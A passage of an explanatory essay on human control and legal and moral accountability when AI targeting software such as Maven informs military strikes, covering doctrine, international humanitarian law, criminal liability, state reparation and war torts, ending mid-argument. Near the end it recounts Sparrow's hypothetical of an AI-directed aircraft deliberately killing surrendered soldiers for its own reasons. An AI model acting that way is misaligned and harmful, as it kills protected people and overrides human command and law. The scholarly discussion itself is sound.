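# Human control and accountability when autonomous military systems inform or make decisions to use force

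## How does a machine's report become a decision to use force?

Armed forces use software to find possible targets in sensor data, rank them and propose ways to attack them. Some weapons attack objects that no person selected beforehand. Debates about human control are about the part people play, and should play, in directing and checking these systems. When an attack goes wrong, accountability concerns who must explain the result and face consequences. Lawyers, philosophers, engineers and officers write about both subjects, often using the same words for different things.

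The process usually begins with a cue, which is a machine's report that an object or person may be a target or a threat. The cue goes to a person or another system for action. Several decisions come between the cue and an explosion, and software is now involved in most of them.

### From detection to attack

The United States military handles a target in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The phrase goes back to October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force chief of staff, predicted that his service would soon be able to find, fix or track, and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts that "engage" and "assess" were added later. The Department of Defense's joint targeting doctrine (2018) gives the fullest public account of the steps. The department revised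 that doctrine in September 2024 and April 2026 but has not released the new text.

A 2020 Army exercise shows how a contact, an object that a sensor has detected but nobody has yet identified, can become a target. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), which relays a Bloomberg report, describes soldiers at a base in North Carolina studying satellite images while a computer program scanned the same images for targets. The program picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted the soldiers to confirm it. After they did, the system sent a message to a truck-mounted rocket launcher. The soldiers' confirmation is the only human decision in this account, but doctrine would have called for many more if the tank had been an operational one in a war.

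A detection that meets enough criteria becomes an "emerging target", which staff can then mark for prompt attack, hand to planners for later, keep under watch, discard or place on the no-strike list. Software can do the initial screening of the data. During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, a spokesman for US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said AI was being used this way so that analysts could concentrate on verification (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). This arrangement lets analysts catch a false report, but they are less likely to notice an object the software missed unless somebody is also looking at the raw images.

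Fixing the tank means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. The doctrine requires a positive identification, a location accurate enough for the weapon, and an estimate of how long the target will stay open to attack. Software can supply the coordinates, but the soldiers in North Carolina judged that the shape was a tank, and every later step depends on that judgement. Tracking then keeps the target in view until the attack has had its effect. Machines do most of this, though people still set priorities for scarce sensors. If the sensors lose the tank behind a building, the doctrine requires the staff to return to the fix step, and possibly to the beginning, because the vehicle that emerges may be a different one.

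People make the most serious decisions in the step called "target". Operations staff check that attacking the tank would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when a force may fire). They also check for restrictions on the target, estimate the damage to anything nearby, and compare weapons. Someone with the authority then approves one option. Software does more in this step than it used to. Defense One (2026) lists matching munitions to targets among the core functions of the Maven Smart System, the main American targeting platform. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a Pentagon demonstration of the platform turning an observed threat into a set of options for a commander.

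During engagement, a crew must receive and understand the order. Identification of the target continues in case something changes that should stop the attack. People decide whether to call the attack off, while software can relay the order and guide the weapon. In the last step, assessment, Maven can analyse the results of a strike, but someone must decide whether to strike again. After a confirmed miss, the doctrine allows a second attack if the target's priority and the supply of weapons justify it.

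These steps can run together. When the system that detects a target can also attack it, the doctrine accepts a "much abbreviated" process of coordination and approval, and a single armed aircraft may carry out every step from finding the target to engaging it. The sequence lists six matters to settle but does not guarantee a pause for thought at each one.

### Support systems, semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons

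Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that collects, ranks or recommends information or targets and leaves the decision to a person. It began in 2017 as an experiment to help analysts search drone footage. The current version, built by the company Palantir, draws on more than 150 data sources. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that before the Iran campaign the platform, with the language model Claude installed on it, generated hundreds of possible targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before.

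Weapons fall into categories according to who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy, defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Such a system may still find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself in the final approach. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small armed drone that circles before it dives (a "loitering munition"), fit this definition. The operator largely piloted the drone and chose the target, which its guidance could then pursue even after the radio link failed.

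Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects radar transmitters and attacks them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, so the category is older than modern AI and does not depend on it. Whoever launches such a weapon knows what kind of target it will attack but, as A News explained in November 2026, may not know which specific target it will strike, or when and where.

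The boundary is less firm than the definitions suggest. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group that an operator can select, but a model of tank does not. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one, the directive can be read to mean either that the swarm is still attacking the group the operator selected or that it is now selecting targets itself.

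A second set of terms describes the person's role. A human in the loop must approve each engagement. A human on the loop can watch and stop it, and a human out of the loop can do neither. Just Security matches "in" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on" to what the Pentagon calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The same weapon can be used in more than one of these ways, because orders and procedures determine how much it does alone, within the limits of its engineering. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can carry out a whole mission under supervision. Yet in 2023 the company's chief executive described a practice in which the operator makes the final decision on every target.

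It also matters which decisions the human in the loop makes. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, drawing on the same Bloomberg story, reports that the targeting doctrine approved that April describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. A military could keep a person at the approval stage and still automate almost everything that leads up to it.

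### Decisions that shape force without firing

Many of the steps leading up to approval are force-relevant decisions. These affect whether, where or at what a military force fires, or who is exposed to danger, but they are not themselves decisions to fire.

Software can nominate targets. When it ranks hundreds of candidates, the order of the list determines which ones a busy staff examines, and a commander who rejects one entry is likely to turn to the next. Software can also classify a contact as hostile, which can leave less time for second thoughts. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that detects and tracks aerial threats such as drones and automatically aims a gun at them. Once the system treats an object as a threat, the gun is already pointing at it. When the contact is a person, the classification can carry an unexamined assumption. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons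 Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* quotes a 2023 warning from the State of Palestine that a system might associate all males of military age with combatants.

A machine's report can endanger people even when no one is planning an attack. In mine hunting, whose stages differ from those above, an unmanned vehicle surveys a shipping channel, its software reports no mines, and an officer opens the channel to traffic. If the software missed a mine, crews who relied on the report could run into it. The American directive would not apply to the survey vehicle, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. Many machines that produce cues therefore fall outside the best-known policy on military autonomy.

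### Three rules of law

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies whatever technology an attacker uses. Three of its rules recur throughout the debate:

- Distinction: attackers must tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and must not direct attacks at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
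- Precautions in attack: they must do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Identifying the tank in the fix step is largely a matter of distinction. Estimating the damage around it supplies one side of the proportionality judgement. The other side is the value of destroying this tank today, which depends on the commander's plan. The duty to take precautions applies throughout the sequence. All three rules judge people by what they knew, expected and could have done at the time, so civilian deaths do not by themselves prove a breach, and a reckless attack is still unlawful if it happens to harm no civilians. None of the rules lists tasks that a person must do without a machine. Tim McFarland, a legal scholar cited by JURIST, finds no IHL rule that necessarily excludes a degree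 of reliance on machines. The dispute is over how much people can rely on machines and still make the judgements that the rules require.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

When an attack goes wrong, people ask who was responsible, which can mean at least four things. Causal contribution means helping to cause the result. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or credit for it. Legal liability means being subject by law to a penalty or a duty to repair the damage. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to others and face consequences for it.

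In a hypothetical case, a military database lists a building as a barracks. The entry was correct when a clerk made it, but the building has since become a clinic. Targeting software uses the database and places the building near the top of a target list. A staff officer checks the entry as the procedure requires, a commander approves the strike, and a pilot carries it out, killing patients. Months earlier, the head of the database section had learned that many entries for the district were out of date but had said nothing because correcting them would have delayed the list.

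The clerk helped cause the bombing, since nobody would have bombed the clinic without the old entry, but the clerk did nothing wrong. Most of the blame belongs to the section head, who knew of the danger and could have acted. The state may be legally liable and can owe reparation for its forces' failure to verify the target, even if no court convicts anyone. The commander is the person an inquiry will summon and superiors may dismiss, despite having known nothing of the backlog. The software also helped cause the bombing, but nobody can sensibly punish it or demand reasons from it as they can from the commander.

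Stale data is a realistic danger. *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, an article from the Bulgarian outlet Money.bg, reports that people familiar with the Pentagon's preliminary findings attributed an American strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab to outdated coordinates. Those findings do not establish what part, if any, software played.

### Why approval is not enough

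Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes that promise alongside an Army demonstration in which Maven allowed 20 people to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If the smaller team produces the same output, each member is responsible for a hundred times as much of it. After three weeks, the American campaign in Iran had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures cited by Newsmax, or one every three to five minutes around the clock. Keeping Cooper's promise at that rate requires people to check hundreds of targets a day. The rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given strike, because many teams work in parallel and planners prepare some targets far in advance.

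An officer's formal approval may add little human control if the officer sees only the evidence that the software selected, has no time to look for more, or has no practical power to refuse. Advocates of meaningful human control want people to have access to other evidence, time to examine it, and the power to refuse. Even when there is time, the check can be weakened by automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite conflicting evidence or to miss what the machine did not flag. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must still know when to question a recommendation.

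Better software might make a light check safer. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg they hoped software would automatically compare targets with public maps and flag anomalies for a person to review, which might have flagged the clinic. But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of early American use of AI targeting in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm. Even when a target list is accurate, the decision to strike the targets on it can be mistaken, and targeting software does not address that problem. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems in Iran had largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. One of the officials, Steven Feldstein, added that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

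Under the April 2026 doctrine, commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. A commander who approves a strike after a glance is therefore as formally responsible as one who studied it for a day, but is far less likely to notice that a building identified as a barracks is actually a clinic.

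## Who is legally answerable when a machine's cue leads to a wrongful attack?

Military doctrine makes a commander responsible for every strike she approves, but courts apply narrower tests. They ask which rule somebody broke, what that person knew, and whether the court has jurisdiction over that person or government. A hypothetical case shows how much liability depends on the facts.

A drone circles over a farming district near a front line. Its software labels a lorry a rocket launcher. An analyst forwards the cue to a commander, the commander approves an attack, and an operator fires a missile. The lorry was carrying irrigation pipes, and the six farm workers riding on it die. There are four versions of the case:

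- Honest mistake: the software has done well in tests. The analyst compares the image with one from a second camera, and in both the pipes look like launch tubes. Nobody has time for a further check before a real launcher could fire.
- Low threshold: the commander, afraid of missing a launcher, has told technicians to make the software raise an alert on weak evidence. She knows that most alerts now concern ordinary lorries, yet she approves attacks without looking at the images.
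- Known defect: a test report shows that the software often mistakes lorries carrying pipes for launchers. The commander has read the report and adds no extra check.
- Deliberate attack: the commander knows that the lorry carries farm workers and wants them dead. She uses the software's label as a pretext.

### What the attackers had to check

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, contains most of the modern rules on attacks. Its Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. Many states have declared that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its law of war manual also requires feasible precautions.

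The duty to verify falls on people. The commander may use the software's label as evidence, but the label does not excuse her for skipping a further check she could have made. How much she can check depends on time and equipment. If the launcher might fire within two minutes, the analyst may have time for one more camera angle. If the lorry is parked and the drone has fuel for three hours, she loses little by waiting to see what the workers unload. Software that finds a target earlier can therefore increase the checking that the law requires, because it leaves more time to look.

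Lawyers commonly apply the article's duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack to anyone able to stop the attack, because the duty is not addressed specifically to planners and decision-makers. If the operator sees workers sitting on the pipes while the missile is in flight and can still steer it into an empty field, he must do so.

Lawyers often judge such decisions by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. In the *Galić* case (2003), the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia framed the standard as that of a reasonably well-informed person in the accused's position, making reasonable use of that information. When the information includes a software cue, it should also include what the commander knows about the software. A commander who has learned that half of all alerts are false cannot reasonably treat an alert as an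 identification. It is less clear how much she must find out about a tool that nobody has warned her about.

By this standard, the attackers who made the honest mistake probably met their duty, and the commander in the other versions did not. But a breach of Article 57 is not automatically a war crime. To convict, a prosecutor must also prove the accused's state of mind.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

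Additional Protocol I treats certain attacks on civilians as "grave breaches" when they are committed "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury. According to Crootof's *War Torts* (2016), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commentary on the protocol takes "wilfully" to cover both intent and recklessness. A reckless person accepts that harm may result without being certain that it will. Ordinary negligence, such as an analyst forgetting to use an available second camera, falls outside the definition, though the commentary adds that a failure to seek precise information deserves at least disciplinary punishment.

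Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a crime requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision says otherwise. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Crootof reads the article as extending the "wilful" standard to all serious violations of humanitarian law, and she treats reckless use of a weapon as a crime. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) argues instead that Article 30 excludes both recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, a civil-law concept for foreseeing a possible harm and accepting the risk. It cites the ICC's *Katanga* case, in which the judges declined to extend liability to people who had merely foreseen or accepted a risk.

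An early ruling in the court's first case, against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, had allowed *dolus eventualis*, but later chambers rejected it. The narrower reading also fits the text better, since a commander who thinks a lorry might be civilian is not aware that civilians will die. A prosecutor could still argue that if the commander approves a hundred attacks knowing that sixty of the lorries are ordinary ones, she can be practically certain that civilians will die, even though she cannot say in which attack. The defence would answer that the charge concerns one particular lorry, which she thought might well be a launcher.

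The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises research by the lawyer Marta Bo on indiscriminate attacks carried out by people working with machines. Even under the broader standard, a lower form of intent could be insufficient to hold someone responsible in most of the situations she studied, because automation changes the conditions in which people think about a target. A person must be aware of a risk before she can accept it, and a commander who sees a clear label and a high confidence score may never consider that the vehicle could be a farm lorry.

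In law, a "responsibility gap" exists when a crime seems to have taken place but nobody had the guilty mind that the crime requires. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) describes the gap as covering a human who relies on an algorithm as well as an algorithm that acts by itself. Keeping a person in the loop does not close the gap if that person sincerely believes the machine's output is correct.

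### Who is liable in each version

In the honest mistake, nobody is criminally liable, because the analyst, the commander and the operator all believed they were attacking a launcher. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes liability if the accused therefore lacked the required intent or knowledge, and the article does not say that the mistake must be reasonable. A careless but sincere commander would probably escape conviction at the ICC too, though she might still face discipline or a national prosecution. Crootof notes that American military law punishes culpable negligence that causes an unlawful death, and that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow convictions for war crimes committed negligently.

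In the low-threshold version, the commander's liability depends on how the dispute over recklessness is resolved. A low threshold produces more false alarms but misses fewer launchers, and it isn't wrongful in itself, because a headquarters that examines every alert can use it safely. The commander is at fault for using it while approving targets without looking. A court applying the "wilfully" standard of Additional Protocol I could convict her. At the ICC she would have a strong defence, and the prosecutor would also have to show that she directed an attack against civilians, because the Rome Statute contains no separate crime of indiscriminate attack. The technicians who changed the setting and the analyst who passed on the alerts would be liable only if they knew how she meant to use it and had the required intent. The operator, who received an approved target and no hint of how she had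 approved it, probably committed no crime.

The case against a commander is stronger if she knew about a defect. Crootof considers it an easy case when someone recklessly uses an autonomous weapon in a city although it cannot tell lawful from unlawful targets. *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the Lieber Institute at West Point, similarly argues that deploying a system with serious, foreseeable targeting defects can lead to war-crimes liability. Both discuss weapons that select targets themselves. The lorry commander has less excuse, since she personally approved the strike after reading about the fault. A court would still need to know how often the fault appeared. If the software mistook half of all pipe lorries for launchers, her approval was little better than a guess, but if it mistook one in a thousand, her approval might not have been reckless.

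The outcome also depends on who had the report. If the manufacturer never shared it, the commander has again made an honest mistake, and the question becomes whether the company or the officials who bought the software did anything wrong.

In the deliberate attack, the commander is guilty under either treaty. An analyst who knew the label was false and forwarded it to help her would be an accomplice, and so would an operator who knew he was firing at civilians. Her order would not excuse the operator, because an order to kill civilians is manifestly unlawful. The software matters only as evidence, because the commander could claim she believed its label. A record showing that she had opened a clear image of the workers could disprove that claim.

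*Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) points out that the Rome Statute punishes directing an attack at civilians, while the parallel crimes in Additional Protocol I require death or serious injury. So if the missile had missed and hurt no one, the commander who meant to kill the workers would still have committed a crime under the Rome Statute, but not one of the parallel crimes in Additional Protocol I.

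The same distinction affects people who fail to act. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* presents Bo's example of a weapon that is programmed to attack tanks but goes after a bus full of civilians, while someone who could stop it does nothing. Criminal law sometimes treats letting a result happen the same as causing it, but according to Opinio Juris, this reasoning seems to apply only to crimes defined by a result. It fits the protocol's offences more easily than those of the Rome Statute. An operator who watches the workers climb onto the lorry and lets the missile continue has plainly broken the duty to cancel under Article 57, but whether he has committed a war crime may depend on which legal system he is tried under.

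### Command responsibility

A superior can also be liable for crimes that other people commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if forces under her effective command and control commit crimes that she knew or should have known about, and she failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is close to a negligence standard, so Article 28 covers some carelessness that Article 30 does not. One could therefore argue that the software should be treated as a subordinate and the commander held liable for failing to supervise it.

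Crootof argues that the doctrine of command responsibility does not fit autonomous systems. It depends on a crime by a subordinate, and software cannot form the intent that a crime requires. The commander must have effective control, but she cannot punish a machine and may be unable to stop one that reacts faster than she does. She must also have had reason to know of the danger. The Yugoslav tribunal required information alarming enough to justify further inquiry, and it is uncertain whether an error by one drone would put her on notice about every drone with the same software. Knowing that machines sometimes fail cannot be enough, because soldiers sometimes commit crimes too, and by the same logic every commander would always be on notice.

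Under the Rome Statute, a commander can go to prison for carelessly failing to supervise a sergeant who commits murder, but probably commits no crime by carelessly trusting faulty software.

The Lieber Institute's article states that command responsibility fails when applied to autonomous weapons because the doctrine was designed for human hierarchies, but later recommends it as a key way to hold commanders liable for systems they should have known were dangerous. The recommendation makes sense as a proposal for new law but is hard to defend as a reading of Article 28, which refers to forces that commit crimes.

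Marco Sassòli, a humanitarian lawyer whom Crootof cites, offers a simpler answer. He argues that a commander's responsibility for an autonomous weapon is closer to direct responsibility than to command responsibility. An officer who orders an artillery barrage answers for her own decision to fire, rather than for a failure to supervise. This is persuasive in the lorry case because the commander approved the strike herself. But direct responsibility requires the prosecutor to prove that the commander acted with intent or, where the law allows it, recklessness. Sassòli's answer therefore identifies the right defendant, but she would not be guilty if she had made an honest mistake.

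The ordinary doctrine still applies to the commander's superiors. A general who learns that she is killing farm workers on purpose and does nothing can be liable under Article 28. In the low-threshold version, the general can be liable only if the commander's recklessness was a crime, so the dispute over Article 30 affects the general too.

Some lawyers would rewrite the doctrine to cover machines. As Crootof formulates such a rule, a person would be liable if they had effective control over an autonomous weapon, knew or had reason to know that it tended to violate humanitarian law, and failed to take reasonable preventive measures. Crootof opposes the change because it would amount to punishing negligence. Fatal accidents are common in war, and if negligence were enough, nearly every commander would be a criminal. Prosecutors would then pick defendants for political reasons or bring no cases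 at all. The rule would also treat carelessness with an autonomous weapon as a crime but not equal carelessness with a howitzer, which would be hard to justify.

Her warning about overreach applies more strongly to a rule on simple negligence than to one limited to gross negligence. As Crootof acknowledges, tribunals already apply something like gross negligence to commanders who ignore their soldiers' crimes. This has not undermined international criminal law, though the doctrine remains controversial. A rule limited to gross negligence could hold careless users of software liable in the same way as careless supervisors of soldiers, and would still leave honest mistakes unpunished.

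### Legal review of new weapons

The decisions that made the strike likely may have come years before the drone took off. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policies. A review of the drone's software might have revealed the confusion over pipes. Engineers could then have corrected it, or commanders could have guarded against it with an extra check.

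The article was written with weapons in mind, and the lorry software does not fire anything, so a state could treat it as an ordinary information system and skip the review. But the phrase "means or method of warfare" is broad enough to include software that identifies targets for attack. That is the better reading where commanders rely on the software's output, although not all states accept it.

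Systems that learn during use create a different problem. GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, distinguishes offline learning, in which training ends before deployment, from online learning, in which the software continues to change in the field. Reviewers can in principle test systems that learn offline. GIGA argues that online learning makes a review before deployment meaningless, because the system in use may no longer be the one the lawyers approved. This is a strong argument against relying on a single review. A state could address this problem by freezing the software after approval and repeating the tests before each update, but the system would then adapt more slowly to the enemy.

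Reviews also affect individual liability, because they create a record of who knew what. The American law professor Geoffrey Corn has proposed "procurement responsibility", which would make the officials who acquire a weapon answerable for objectively foreseeable failures of the review process. Under current criminal law, an official who approved the software without reading the test results would be difficult to convict. Crootof regards Corn's idea as another form of criminal negligence, with the same drawbacks she finds in the other forms. The proposal is attractive because it would cover officials who had months to study the software, while the commander had only minutes.

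### What the state owes

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation. Nobody has to prove that an official had a guilty mind. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. In the low-threshold, known-defect and deliberate versions, the commander's state has therefore committed a wrong and owes full reparation. That can include restoring what was lost, paying compensation, and acknowledging the breach or apologising. For six deaths, it mainly means compensation and an acknowledgement.

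Writers disagree about how attribution applies to machines. Crootof would attribute whatever an autonomous weapon does to the state that fields it, whether the machine is more like a rifle or a soldier. According to the Lieber Institute's article, attribution is difficult when a system acts unpredictably and without specific human direction. Crootof's argument is stronger, because a member of the armed forces decides to launch the weapon even if nobody chooses its targets. Unpredictability matters more to whether the state broke a rule. In the honest mistake, the people who killed the lorry crew did everything feasible, so the state has probably broken no rule and owes nothing.

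Where there is a breach, the dead workers' families usually have no claim of their own, because the right to reparation generally belongs to their state. In 2022 the International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between governments, ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm to people, property and the environment during a war. Abraham (2023), in *Frameworks for Accountability*, notes that the court regarded individuals as the ultimate beneficiaries but gave them no right to start proceedings or receive the money directly. The court awarded overall sums without calculating each injury, and one judge complained that they had been "snatched from thin air". This approach helps a claimant who cannot document thousands of deaths, but it is less useful to six families who want a finding about one lorry.

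Getting a case before the court is also hard, because both governments must accept its jurisdiction. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Iran sued, and the United States contested jurisdiction but agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting fault. When families sue in another country's courts, the law often shields foreign governments, and the evidence about the targeting software may be classified.

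Some governments pay victims voluntarily. According to Crootof, the United States paid about $32 million between 2001 and the spring of 2007 to injured civilians and the families of those killed in Afghanistan and Iraq. Voluntary payments can reach people quickly, but the payer decides who receives them and need not explain what went wrong.

### Suing the manufacturer

The victims' families might try to hold the company that built the software responsible. Criminal law is unlikely to help them, because engineers, like commanders, are liable for a war crime only if they contributed to it with the required state of mind. A civil suit could succeed if the families showed that the company was negligent or that its product was defective. In the United States, a manufacturer that supplies the military has a special defence.

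The government contractor defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards. The government's contract had required such a hatch. The Supreme Court held that a company escapes liability under state law if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the company warned the government about their dangers.

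In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court explained the limits of this protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. The case concerned a suicide bomber whom the contractor Fluor had employed at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him as its contract and the base rules required. Winston Hencely, a soldier who suffered brain injuries in the attack, sued Fluor under South Carolina law. The court allowed the suit to continue by six votes to three, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained about. The majority cited an example from *Boyle*, in which a manufacturer remains liable for leaving a safety feature out of an air conditioner if the government specified only its cooling power.

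If the army had asked for software that found nine in ten launchers and left the method to the company, a company that failed to test it on ordinary farm traffic would be in a similar position to the air-conditioner maker. If the army had specified the low threshold, received software that met it and been clearly warned about false alarms, the company would be protected. A company that hid the report about pipes would have trouble meeting the requirement to warn. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) describes the opening for plaintiffs as a gap between what the government wanted and what the contractor did.

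The farm workers' families may have less room to sue than Hencely did. He was an American soldier whose case involved services on a base, while they would be foreigners suing over a weapon used abroad. The Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners bring some claims under international law in American courts, presumably does not cover events abroad unless they are closely connected to the United States. Even if the families had the right court and a valid claim, the company could argue that the commander, not its software, chose to attack, and that judging its product would mean judging her decision.

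Justice Samuel Alito raised a similar concern in his dissent in *Hencely*, warning that Fluor would try to blame the military, demand sensitive documents and question commanders about wartime decisions. The majority answered that a contractor's departure from its instructions is not the military's own decision. That distinction was fairly clear at Bagram, where Fluor had broken rules about escorting workers. With targeting software, soldiers and engineers may adjust the same settings over several months, and a court could struggle to determine who chose the threshold.

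### War torts

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argues that criminal law is the wrong remedy when a weapon causes harm that nobody intended or recklessly risked. In a 2016 article, she proposed making states pay for "war torts", which she defined as serious violations of humanitarian law. A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can seek compensation. States would be strictly liable for the actions of their autonomous weapons, so a claimant would not have to prove negligence. She reasons that states choose to buy the weapons, are best placed to make them safer, and can afford to compensate the victims.

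She also thinks separating payment from guilt might make governments more willing to accept responsibility. The American settlement over the Iranian airliner fits this theory, since the United States paid but resisted accusations of a criminal massacre. But a single settlement, eight years after the event, does not show that governments would agree in advance to pay for every mistake.

In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) extended the proposal beyond autonomous weapons, so that states would pay for lawful as well as unlawful acts in war that harm civilians. After an honest mistake, the families could then recover without showing that anyone had behaved badly, whereas under a rule limited to violations they could lose because the commander did everything feasible. In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) adds that governments now set up separate bodies for particular crises, such as the proposed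 claims commission for Ukraine, which help specific and politically popular groups but leave out everyone else.

Abraham's main objection is that the wider scheme compensates too much and confuses two kinds of harm. Under peacetime law, people may not injure one another without consent or authority, but the law of war permits some injury, including incidental harm to civilians that is not excessive. Abraham argues that if a state must pay for that harm as though it were a wrong, humanitarian law would treat the same harm as both permissible and wrongful. He would require a state to pay only when it has broken the law of war.

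The contradiction is less serious than it looks, because a government can compensate someone for a loss without declaring that it acted unlawfully, as governments do when they take land for a road. Abraham himself accepts that an administrative no-fault scheme alongside a fault-based one would ease some of his concerns. The no-fault scheme is the one that would help the farm workers' families, since no one was at fault in their case.

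Another objection is that Crootof leaves open whether victims or their governments would have the right to claim compensation. Abraham observes that if only governments could claim, political considerations would decide which cases went forward, and governments would control the money. Yet he also believes that reparation under international law should remain a matter between states, so he identifies a weakness in her plan without offering victims' families a direct remedy.

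A rich state might treat compensation as a running cost and keep using a bad system. Crootof hopes that payments would encourage states to reduce civilian harm, although, according to Abraham, she doubts that they would directly make states more careful. The effect would depend largely on the amounts and on whether payment came with a public account of the cause. The scheme also could not bind governments that refused to join, which might include those with the most advanced weapons.

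### Missing law and missing investigations

The four versions fail to produce accountability for different reasons. In the honest-mistake version, the law deliberately withholds punishment, and lawyers disagree about whether that is a gap. Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, rejects the idea that mistakes in war will always leave such gaps, with or without AI. Whether anyone can be morally to blame for such a death is a separate question. The families' lack of compensation is a clearer gap that a treaty could close. The low-threshold version falls into a gap in the Rome Statute that some other laws already fill.

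Existing law already covers the deliberate attack. If the commander never stands trial, it will be because her own government did not investigate and no other court could. The ICC can generally act only when the crime took place in a member state or the accused is a national of one, unless the United Nations Security Council refers the situation or a state accepts the court's jurisdiction. The United States, Russia, China and Israel are not members. Even when the ICC has jurisdiction, it must leave the case to national authorities that are genuinely pursuing it. A new offence for AI-assisted attacks would not remove any of these obstacles.

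Investigators also need to know what happened inside the system. The Lieber Institute's article recommends requiring targeting software to keep logs so that courts can judge whether a harm was foreseeable. For the lorry, the useful entries would be the software version, the threshold that day, the images each person opened and how long they looked at them. Without these entries, the low-threshold case could look like an honest mistake, because the file would contain the same label, approval and photograph of a burnt-out lorry in either case.

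## Can a harm occur for which nobody is morally responsible?

The people who honestly mistook a lorry full of pipes for a rocket launcher would probably not be convicted, but they might still deserve moral blame. Some philosophers argue that autonomous weapons will cause deaths for which nobody deserves even moral blame, even though a soldier who caused the same deaths would be blameworthy. They call this a responsibility gap. A death by lightning is not a responsibility gap, because nobody expects anyone to answer for it.

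### The argument from control

The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible, because he knew how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible instead. In both cases the responsible party is the one who had control, which for Matthias means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. This way of assigning responsibility fails for machines that keep learning after they are sold. If the lifts in an office tower adapt to traffic by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable, and neither the maker nor the owner can foresee which ones.

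The application to war is the work of Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not misidentified them. It has reasons for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Taken together, the two papers support this argument:

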